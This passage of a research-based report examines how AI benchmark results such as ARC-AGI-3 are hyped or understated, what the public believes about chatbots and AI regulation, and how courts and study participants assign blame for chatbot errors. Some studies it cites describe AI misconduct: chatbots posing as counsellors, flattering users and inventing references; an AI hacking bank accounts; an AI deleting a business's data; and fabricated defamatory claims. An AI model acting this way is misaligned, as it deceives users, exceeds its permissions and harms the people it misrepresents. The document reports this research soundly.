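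Even ARC Prize, which owns the test, shortened its findings in a post on X. Its report states that on 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person tested. In the post, reproduced in Marcus (2026), *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize wrote that the model "surpasses human performance" on 96% of levels, though it did give both harness scores.

In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 Astra on its results page at "100.00%" without naming the adapter. In Brazil, the headline of TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) paired the score with users' complaints but didn't mention the setup. In China, 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批"史上最差"，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) led with testers who hated the model, then reported that it had beaten the human baseline, using 64.1% fewer moves on the 25 public games. But the public games are the easy ones, and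 ARC Prize refuses to rank models on them. It also released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves.

A headline can state the conditions behind a result. Buntz's (2026) September headline in *Research & Development World* led with the 62.7% and also mentioned the adapter and its near-perfect result.

Readers who see only "100%" may well infer that the model gets everything right, or that it reasons at least as well as a person at any task, since people readily generalise from one success to others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, and reports that feedback was mostly negative. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can discover an unstated goal, but the designers fixed each goal in advance and the game signals when the player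 has reached it. When a user makes a request, the goal is often not fixed in advance and nothing signals that the model has met it.

### When the name of a test makes the claim

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that the names of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, mislead people about what the models can do. She called such names "wishful mnemonics", a phrase from Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticised programmers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND", as if the name settled what the code did. If researchers call a test "reading comprehension" and a model beats the average person on it, journalists will report that computers now read better than people. In one well-known test of this kind, the model had to find the answer in a short passage supplied with the question.

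The benchmark ARC-AGI has an ambitious name. The first version, from 2019, was called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says its tests measure the gap between current AI and that goal. A reader could reasonably take a score of 100% to mean that the gap has closed.

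When OpenAI claimed AGI in September, ARC Prize wrote that it was not claiming GPT-6 Astra was AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, called the result impressive but, "despite the name of the task", no proof of AGI. He expected many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

The foundation calls the gap a moving target and is already building ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether models can invent new ideas. But if every test stops counting as a test of general intelligence once a model passes it, no score could ever support the claim in the name "ARC-AGI". Mitchell would advise giving the test a narrower name, such as one that refers to learning the rules of small games.

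### What people read about AI

A single launch shows how a claim can lose its conditions, but not how often this happens. Researchers who study the language used about AI have examined much larger collections of text.

*Ask Me Anything ◕‿◕* (Bareis, 2026) examined how ChatGPT came to seem so important. It drew on the websites of six chatbots, including archived versions; posts, blog entries and interviews from well-known technology figures; and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis defines hype as a social dynamic in which people stage and circulate an exaggerated, implausible promise of value for their own advantage. Hype requires an audience as well as a promoter, so journalists and users who pass the promise on help create it.

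Bareis describes four recurring themes. Companies presented language models as sources of knowledge, a choice Bareis calls strategic ignorance. Journalists focused on chatbots' uncanny behaviour and covered the companies' rivalry as a battle. Prominent figures described AI as either a coming apocalypse or an almost religious calling. Fear can also promote a product, because a chatbot that might end the world seems powerful. The first theme fits the finding that 45% of Americans think a chatbot looks up answers in a database, although Bareis studied texts and didn't measure what readers believed.

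The definition is hard to apply because an analyst has to decide which promises are implausible, and the answer can change. In August 2024, few people would have found it plausible that AI would soon help prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it, working with Claude. Bareis's account of why promoters exaggerate can hold even if some of their claims come true, but calling a claim "hype" doesn't show that it is false.

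*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a quantitative analysis of 21,773 English-language news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts about language models in health, from December 2022 to December 2024. Their tone was generally positive and became more so over time. Most described isolated cases rather than wider effects on society. The risks they mentioned were mostly about wrong information, and they rarely explained that a language model generates its text, unlike older sources of information. Posts on TikTok and Reddit covered mental health and wellbeing more than the professional outlets did, but said little about risks.

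People who learn about chatbots from this material would hear that chatbots can be wrong but seldom why. The surveys show a similar pattern, with two-thirds of adults rejecting the idea that a connected AI never makes things up but only 28% choosing next-word guessing. This similarity doesn't show that the coverage caused the beliefs, and coverage of health may differ from coverage of AI in general.

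General news coverage of AI became gloomier after ChatGPT's launch. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund analysed more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 articles published in the six months before and after the launch. Media attention to AI rose tenfold. Journalists quoted or discussed experts and political leaders more, and associated AI more closely with danger. They also changed the kind of threat they described and the human-like qualities they gave AI. These findings are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, because the news can include both a story about one patient's successful diagnosis and a story about extinction, and both credit AI with great ability.

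Some of the human-like wording starts with researchers. *AnthroScore* (2024) introduced the method of comparing "he" or "she" with "it" that Cheng and colleagues later used on metaphors. It applied the method to 15 years of research papers and the news stories that cited them. The papers' wording became steadily more human-like, most of all in papers about language models, and the news headlines were more human-like than the papers. Part of that difference may come from the headline format, since a headline writer needs a subject and a short verb, and "AI learns to..." fits more easily than an account of who trained what.

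### Does the wording change what readers believe?

None of these content studies surveyed readers, so evidence that wording affects them has to come from experiments. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues had 260 people work with an assistant after reading a metaphor for it, such as a toddler or an experienced butler. The assistant was secretly a human operator who didn't know which metaphor the person had read, so its performance didn't depend on the metaphor. People who had read a metaphor suggesting low competence rated the assistant more favourably afterwards and were more willing to use it again. In a further study, though, people were keener to try an assistant whose metaphor suggested high competence. Overstating an assistant's competence may therefore attract new customers but disappoint them once they use it.

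Chen and colleagues' companion video also changed what people thought of an AI or how they used it, as did the human-like presentation of Morgan in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment.

These experiments tested introductions to a system, which differ from news reports. Participants went on to use the AI or see its results, so they could correct a bad first impression. Someone who reads that a model scored 100% may never test it. A direct experiment would show two groups the same result, mention the harness and the 70.3% to only one group, and ask both to predict how the model would do on ordinary tasks.

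### Too little credit

Reports can also understate what a model can do. In July 2026 the official ARC-AGI-3 score for GPT-5.6 Sol was 7.8%. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this was because of the harness, the software that runs the model through the test, which made the model discard its reasoning after every move. When the model could keep its reasoning and long histories were condensed, it finished all six levels of one game. No model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that a standard approach, without any company's special settings, keeps the comparison fair. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its argument was sound, and a reader who took 7.8% as the limit of what the model could do would have been wrong.

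The launch of the test had given a similar impression. The foundation wrote that humans could solve 100% of the games and that leading models scored below 1%. The first figure measures whether anyone could finish a game, while the second is a squared measure of efficiency. Models were very bad at the games in March, but putting the two numbers side by side made the human figure look like a score on the same scale.

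People who think a chatbot is just autocomplete have another reason to discount results, because on that view any success must be copied or a lucky guess. But producing text one token at a time sets no clear limit on what the text can accomplish. The theory also doesn't specify which tasks are impossible, so a person can keep believing it through any number of successes.

ARC-AGI-3 is a hard case for the theory because its games are new, wordless and unpublished. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a set of logical rules and made up a shorthand to track the state of play and plan its moves. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world, felt vindicated, but added that nobody knew how robust the ability was.

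More careful sceptics make predictions that can be checked. The foundation's paper argues that models reason well mainly in fields where developers can supply plenty of knowledge and automatic checking. The foundation also suspects that the models had trained heavily on puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. While solving one of those puzzles, a version of Google's Gemini 3 used the test's own colour code, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. Anyone who suspects the same kind of training for ARC-AGI-3 should expect scores to fall sharply on a new kind of test, and can check this when ARC-AGI-4 arrives.

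Sceptics' past predictions about AI have often been too pessimistic. In 2025 sceptics cited OpenAI o3's 3% score on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence against very near-term AGI. GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 95.8%. In the ARC Prize Foundation's own contest, where teams enter systems that can run offline, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more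 optimistic than most people, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

These forecasts cover things that are easy to count, such as test scores and revenue. Todd's results can't show why the public guessed too low, and the autocomplete theory is only one possible explanation. Many people don't follow the subject, and someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 has good reason to remember its mistakes.

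### Hype or denial?

The best evidence for critics of AI hype is how models perform on tests other than the ones used to advertise them. The Next Web reported that Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points in September, the same as the model it replaced and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. People who had read the ARC-AGI-3 headlines would hardly have expected that result. The newest models also fell short when Epoch AI tried them on its own work.

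People who see denial can point to Todd's scoring and to how quickly models have passed tests designed to be hard for them. They can also point out that company leaders, whose forecasts critics had the most reason to distrust, were more accurate than superforecasters.

Much of this evidence is compatible because the two sides are judging different things. Critics of hype mostly study how people present a result on the day it appears, and their complaints about missing conditions and broad names are well supported. The other side mostly looks at change over a year or more, and the evidence over that period supports its view. People still disagree about how far gains on tests carry over to ordinary work, and neither headlines nor forecasts of test scores can resolve this.

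Either mistake can also lead to the other. Someone who learned in September that the 99.9% depended on an adapter might have dismissed the whole result as marketing, and so missed that OpenAI's score on the standard harness, without an adapter, had risen eightfold since July.

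## How do beliefs about AI shape the rules people want and whom they blame?

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, whether or not they use it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey of 1,320 US adults conducted in June and July 2026. It found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 71% chose "too little", compared with 63% of those who had used it many times or almost every day. In groups of this size, that gap could be due to chance.

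The same two groups disagreed much more about AI's future effects. 54% of non-users expected it to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. Many people who like AI evidently also want more rules for it. In an earlier wave, described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 83% of those who expected a very negative effect thought the government had done too little. 43% of those who expected a very positive effect agreed, although they were only 7% of the sample.

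Support for regulation is too broad for people's theories of how AI works to explain much of it. In the Searchlight poll, 28% of adults chose the engineers' theory, that AI answers by guessing the next word. If that sample is comparable with Annenberg's, at least 40% of adults want more regulation without holding that theory. Theories may matter more for which rules people want. Someone who pictures a database might want a law that makes companies correct its entries, while someone who thinks a chatbot learns from each conversation might care more about privacy. Annenberg didn't ask how people think AI works, so its results can't test this.

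Some of the demand for AI regulation has little to do with AI itself. YouGov's *Industry regulation* reports a poll of 1,108 Americans from August 2025, in which each person answered questions about a random half of 42 industries. Of those asked about AI, 71% wanted it more regulated. The figure was 69% for the pharmaceutical industry, 61% for social media and 60% for health care.

### Do people who know more want stricter rules?

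The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict regulation of advanced AI, published a survey that seems to show that beliefs about AI shape the rules people want. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It asked them whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, would gain it later or never would. People who got at least 12 right counted as high scorers (24% of the sample), and those who got seven or fewer as low scorers (15%).

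Respondents then read that "superhuman AI" would far exceed the best people at nearly all mental tasks, and that critics warn of extreme risks.

| View of superhuman AI | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it, or only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Companies should develop it as normal business or as fast as possible | 13% | 15% | 23% |
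| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop it | 79% | 65% | 48% |

The firm also asked about "expert-level AI", which would match skilled professionals. It reports that 71% of high scorers opposed developing it without proof of safety, but its three figures for high scorers add up to 109%. The correct figure is probably about 62%, which would bring the total to 100% and fit the result for the whole sample. The gap between high and low scorers would then be 17 points instead of 26.

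The score partly measures worry. Two of the abilities it covered were deceiving people and acting to avoid being shut down, and respondents earned a point for each one they knew AI already had. Fewer than half got either one right. Anyone who believes that AI can already resist being switched off has an obvious reason to want strict rules, so the link between score and opinion partly reflects which abilities were included. The score also covers what AI can do, not how it works, so a high scorer might still think that chatbots look up their answers.

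Low scorers may also have had weaker opinions or paid less attention to the survey. They were less persuaded by most of AI's benefits as well as by its risks. For example, 68% of them called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers. People who click through a survey without reading it would produce the same pattern, because they would fail the quiz and give fewer definite answers.

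People who used AI daily, worked in technology or rated their own knowledge as advanced supported regulation, but were more open than others to letting companies develop AI freely. Among self-described advanced or expert users, 46% supported unrestricted development. Among daily users, 39% did, the same share as among low scorers on the knowledge test. Self-rated knowledge and test scores showed different patterns, as they did among the students and chatbot users in earlier studies. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was their most popular option, so at least a few gave conflicting answers by supporting both.

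A larger survey, by political scientists rather than campaigners, found a similar link. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, polled 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Respondents counted as knowledgeable if they answered three factual questions correctly. The answers were face recognition, deepfakes and the company Anthropic, so believing that AI is dangerous did not raise anyone's score. More knowledgeable people agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation, even after the researchers allowed for country, age, education, income and how risky people thought AI was. Political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference.

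Neither survey can show that learning about AI makes people want regulation. People who already worry about AI may read more about it, and people who follow the news may know more about AI and expect more of governments. To test the effect of learning, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen group how AI works, then ask that group and an untaught group what rules they want.

### Which rules, and how pollsters ask

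Lundgren and Tallberg also tested which kind of regulation people prefer by asking them to choose between pairs of invented proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed for people's safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Having to choose reveals what people will give up, because they can't agree with everything.

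People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. This effect was about four times as large as that of either who would regulate or whether the rules were national or international. People slightly preferred governments to firms as regulators and international rules to national ones, though Brazilians slightly favoured letting firms regulate themselves and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. For AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference between governments and firms.

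People who thought AI risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally, preferred safety more strongly, while left-right ideology made no difference. This fits the idea that beliefs shape which rules people want, though these beliefs are about what AI will do to society, not how it produces answers. The researchers randomised the proposals but not the beliefs, so this link is also a correlation.

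The wording of a question can change which party appears more supportive of AI regulation. According to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026), 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI. In Annenberg's survey from the same months, 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought the government had done too little. The Annenberg question also let people express dislike of the government, and in early 2026 the president was a Republican. That probably explains much of the reversal, although the polls also used different samples.

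Support for regulation also depends on the reasons or costs people are given. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* reports that 68% of 4,446 adults wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure public safety, but 61% wanted it to do so for economic stability. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, from August 2026, 59% chose strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% chose minimal regulation to promote innovation. That majority for strict regulation is smaller than in the polls that mention no cost. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) cites studies in which support rose when people learned of specific risks, such as misuse in surveillance.

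Support for AI regulation persists when people hear arguments against it. For the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, researchers at the University of Maryland gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, which experts from both camps had checked. Many respondents found the argument that rules would harm innovation persuasive, but majorities of both parties still favoured all five proposals then before Congress. People seem less decided about how much they would give up for regulation. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes respondents as conflicted on how far regulation should go.

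### The maker, the machine or the user

Beliefs about how a chatbot works could also affect whom people hold responsible when it misleads them. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people in the UK and US who said ChatGPT had given them deceptive answers. The researchers used "deceptive" broadly, and the most common complaints were about oversimplified and outdated information. Half held ChatGPT's designers responsible, 21% blamed ChatGPT itself and 10% blamed its users.

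In early 2024 the researchers interviewed 12 of these people. Nine said that ChatGPT couldn't deceive anyone on purpose because it isn't conscious. One said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." Eight blamed the developers, five blamed the company that runs the service, and only one blamed ChatGPT alone, because that was what he dealt with directly. Four partly blamed users, usually mentioning their own ignorance of the technology, much as the Copilot users blamed their prompts.

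These interviews suggest that people who deny that a chatbot has a mind blame those who built it instead. In the survey, education and how often people thought ChatGPT had deceived them both predicted whom they blamed, but how much they said they knew about language models did not. People who thought it had deceived them very often were more inclined to blame the designers.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, looked at behaviour that seems more deliberate. They showed eleven scenarios, each with a neutral reply and a manipulative one, to 34 people aged 18 to 29. In the manipulative replies, the chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, flattered the user, slipped in product recommendations or made up academic references, among other tactics. Participants recognised the manipulation in 83% of cases.

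Shi and colleagues suggest that people's folk theories about a chatbot help determine whether they blame the model, its designers or themselves. Some participants thought the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and others insisted that it was only predicting text. A third group accepted that it has no inner life but still spoke of it as caring or disappointed. The researchers didn't count how many people with each view blamed each party.

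In their data, blame also depended heavily on what the chatbot had done. For the fake counsellor, 22 people blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. For the made-up references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. Every participant judged both scenarios, so some must have blamed different parties in the two cases. A false licence number looks like something a company decided on or allowed, while an invented reference looks like a malfunction. Six people blamed the user for being taken in by flattery, and one of them thought users "just blindly trust" the chatbot.

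### Does blaming the AI let the company off?

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) predicted that people would find more reasons to blame AI systems as the systems approached human intelligence. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. The story involved no company, so the experiment doesn't show whether blaming the AI protects its maker from blame.

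*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports that people who stressed the AI's own part in a harmful decision blamed its developers more, while those who thought it senseless to blame a machine tended to blame developers less. This earlier result is the opposite of what Zhan and colleagues' interviews suggest. People who think it makes sense to blame an AI may be readier to blame everyone involved.

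The answer also depends on how researchers ask the question. If people rate each party separately, they can blame both the AI and the company heavily, as they did in the hacking story, with ratings of 78 and 45. If they have to divide 100 points among the parties, they can only blame the AI more by blaming others less.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 participants to act as jurors in two cases each, from a set that included a kidnapping hoax with a cloned voice and an AI that deleted a business's data. Because American juries often divide fault in percentages, participants split 100 points of fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI. Just over a third (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked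 them to divide the 100 points again without it.

In a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants divided the blame identically, giving 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Each then reassigned the AI's 15 points differently.

| What the participant did | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave all 15 points to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
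| Scaled up every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Gave more to the victim and user, and less to the company | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The second participant's figures are the original shares multiplied by 100/85. A common American rule reduces a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault, so a victim who lost $100,000 would receive $90,000 under the first participant's verdict and $75,000 under the third's.

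In 73% of the 97 cases in which people had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. Much of this was proportional scaling, but in 27% of cases the victim or user gained more than scaling would give them. Everyone received the same instruction, and no comparison group simply answered twice, so some of these changes may have happened without the instruction.

The participants' comments show how beliefs about an AI could affect whom people blame. One participant treated the AI as an independent actor, giving it 65% of the fault for the deleted data and none to the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but treated it as something the company controls, reasoning that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

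Believing that AI has a mind hardly predicted how much fault participants gave it. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants how far the AI systems they use every day can plan, control themselves and feel pain or pleasure. The correlations with the fault they gave the AI were 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feelings, and neither was clearly different from zero. But these questions were about everyday chatbots, not the systems in the stories they read, and two-thirds of participants gave the lowest possible rating on both questions about feelings. Participants' comments focused on how much the company controlled the AI, which the questionnaire didn't ask about.

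## What do courts assume a reasonable person believes about a chatbot?

When someone sues a company over its chatbot's answer, the result may depend on what a "reasonable" or "ordinary" person would have believed about that answer. Judges have to decide what this imaginary person knows about chatbots, usually without survey evidence.

Several areas of law depend on what a reasonable person would believe. In defamation cases, which concern false statements that damage a reputation, judges ask whether a reasonable reader would take the words as fact. In Georgia, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v OpenAI LLC* (2025), the claimant must show that people could have "reasonably understood" the statement as describing actual facts about him. In a claim for negligent misrepresentation, a person who lost money because of false information given carelessly must show that it was reasonable to rely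 on it. In product liability, some American courts treat a product as defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. To decide whether marketing is deceptive under US law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks whether a claim is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something that matters to their choices.

A judge may consider a belief careless, and so unreasonable, even if most people hold it. Under the EU's 2024 directive on product liability, which covers software, the standard is the safety that people are *entitled* to expect, which may differ from what they do expect. So the finding that 45% of American adults think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database can't decide a case by itself, though it could show a judge that an assumption about users is wrong.

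A legal claim can be weaker when the fault behind it is common knowledge. If everyone knows that chatbots invent things, it is less reasonable for a reader to believe one, and an invented answer is no more dangerous than a consumer would expect. Companies sued over false answers have made this argument.

### A reader who had seen it before

In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. After several failed attempts he got a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. ChatGPT had made up the accusation. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, thought the claim was odd and knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

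Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, as Brown and Hummel (2024) reported in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her order. She gave three reasons, any of which would have ended the case.

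One reason Walters lost was that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Another was that OpenAI was not at fault, as Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. He argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would hallucinate, but Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error however careful it had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to show "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce errors, and Walters didn't call anyone to rebut this. The last reason was that Walters had no damages to recover. He admitted that the false summary had done him no harm, and he couldn't seek punitive damages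 because he hadn't asked for a retraction.

Only the first reason concerns what people believe about chatbots, and several facts supported it. According to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), Cason found that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gets facts wrong. Riehl knew from experience that it could produce "flat-out fictional responses". The information in the version he was using also ended before the date of the lawsuit, so it couldn't have included the complaint.

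Cason considered these facts together, so her ruling doesn't establish that a warning alone would have been enough. A post on Goldman's blog points out that if a warning were enough, nobody could win a case like this, since every major chatbot carries one. The post also calls the lawsuit so weak that little can be learned from it about stronger ones.

Riehl, the reader in Cason's case, was also unusual, because he had the experience to distrust the summary and the contacts to check it. In the Searchlight poll, regular users understood chatbots no better than other people did, so a court that assumes experienced users are wary would often be mistaken. And dates are becoming less useful as a clue that an answer is invented, because many chatbots can now search the web. A user who asks about last week's lawsuit has no obvious reason to think the answer must be made up.

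Walters had attacked the warnings in a brief before the ruling. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes him comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may be untrue and then tells it anyway. AEI (2025), a conservative think tank, defends the ruling because it encourages companies to warn users and work on reducing errors. AEI adds that if a journalist prints a chatbot's false claim, the victim has a better chance of suing the newspaper. That helps only when someone publishes the claim, not when a prospective employer reads it in private and hires somebody else.

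### A customer on an airline's website

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) concerned a much smaller dispute. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within a week, and got no refund.

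Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated the claim against Air Canada as negligent misrepresentation. The airline argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it appeared on a fixed page or in a chat.

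The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule by following the link. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust the linked page more than the chatbot, or should have to check one part of a website against another. He therefore found it reasonable to rely on the chatbot, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. It may have been a language model, or an older program that matched questions to prepared replies. Rivers didn't need to know, because the only belief that mattered was that the airline stood behind the information on its website. A customer could believe that whether they thought the chatbot followed a script, looked things up or guessed words. How people think a chatbot works may matter least when the company that runs it is also the authority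 on the question.

The decision has limited weight elsewhere. It came from a small-claims tribunal, not a court, as Business Law Today acknowledges. An employee represented the airline, which referred to its contract terms without producing them. Rivers didn't mention any warning about errors, so the decision doesn't show how he would have treated one.

### A summary at the top of a search page

A German court has considered in more detail what the average user makes of an AI answer. LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, ruled on 28 May against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Two related publishing companies had found that Google's autocomplete suggested searching for the name of their online shop together with the German word for "scam". The overview for that search began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious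 business practices. It warned of subscription traps and advised readers not to pay unjustified bills.

Google's system had confused the publishers with other businesses, though none of the linked pages connected them. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different company and didn't mention the publishers. Anyone who took the link as proof would have made the same mistake as the Copilot user who trusted a citation to a training course called SAGE & THYME.

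Under German law, a search engine that only points to other people's pages has limited liability, but it becomes directly liable if it adopts their content as its own. Judges decide whether it has done so from the viewpoint of a sensible average user who considers all the circumstances. The Munich judges found that the overview was Google's own statement. It was written in new words with its own structure, answered the question directly, and made claims that none of the sources made, and only Google could influence the system that wrote it.

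Google replied that the links showed users that the summary drew on other people's pages, and that users knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it with more research. They compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts protect people from false headlines even when the article inside corrects them, because some readers see only the front page. The overview was also complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users normally had no reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful than Google claimed if everyone treated overviews as unreliable and checked every link.

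The judges were less willing to count the overview as Google's opinion. Google could in principle invoke freedom of expression, but the judges gave this little weight because an algorithm had produced the text and it didn't express a conviction that any person had formed. The court therefore treated the overview as Google's statement when considering the publishers' claim, but mainly as a commercial product when considering Google's defense. These positions are largely consistent, since a manufacturer is responsible for what its machines produce even if they don't express its views. So the court could hold Google responsible without deciding whether the AI believed anything.

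The ruling is a preliminary injunction that forbids Google to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It doesn't award damages, and this kind of order doesn't require proof that Google was at fault. This partly explains the contrast with the Georgia case, where Walters sought damages and had to prove fault. The judges refused to ban one of the statements the publishers complained of because it didn't appear in the overviews and was at most a conclusion that readers might draw.

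Google told Reuters that the Munich case concerned "specific and narrow" errors and that it planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached results comparable to Munich's under different laws, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), and the Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The question isn't settled. A Berlin court ruled on AI search results only days after Munich, and Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) presents the two decisions as part of an emerging debate.

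### A chatbot as a witness

Robby Starbuck, an American activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He listed 22 false statements that Google's AI had made about him between August and October, including that he had a criminal record and had sexually assaulted several people. Google asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Mind Matters (2025), a website critical of claims made for AI, the company argued that a reasonable reader would heed its disclaimers and "the well-known evidence of LLM hallucination".

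In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July. At this stage a Delaware judge must accept the claimant's allegations and ask only whether he could possibly win. Judge Adams didn't decide whether Google's warnings would have stopped a reasonable person from believing the statements. She had no evidence of what the warnings said or who had seen them, and she declined to look them up. She did not follow *Walters* because Cason had ruled after the parties gathered evidence. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that the recipient of a false statement believed it.

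Starbuck alleged that some people had taken the statements seriously. A woman approached him to ask whether the assault allegations were true, and someone else said they believed he had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Adams noted that both had asked Starbuck for confirmation, which suggested that they hadn't dismissed the claims straight away. If they testify, the court will have evidence about real readers who, unlike Riehl, had no special reason for doubt. The complaint doesn't name them, so the lawyers will first have to find them.

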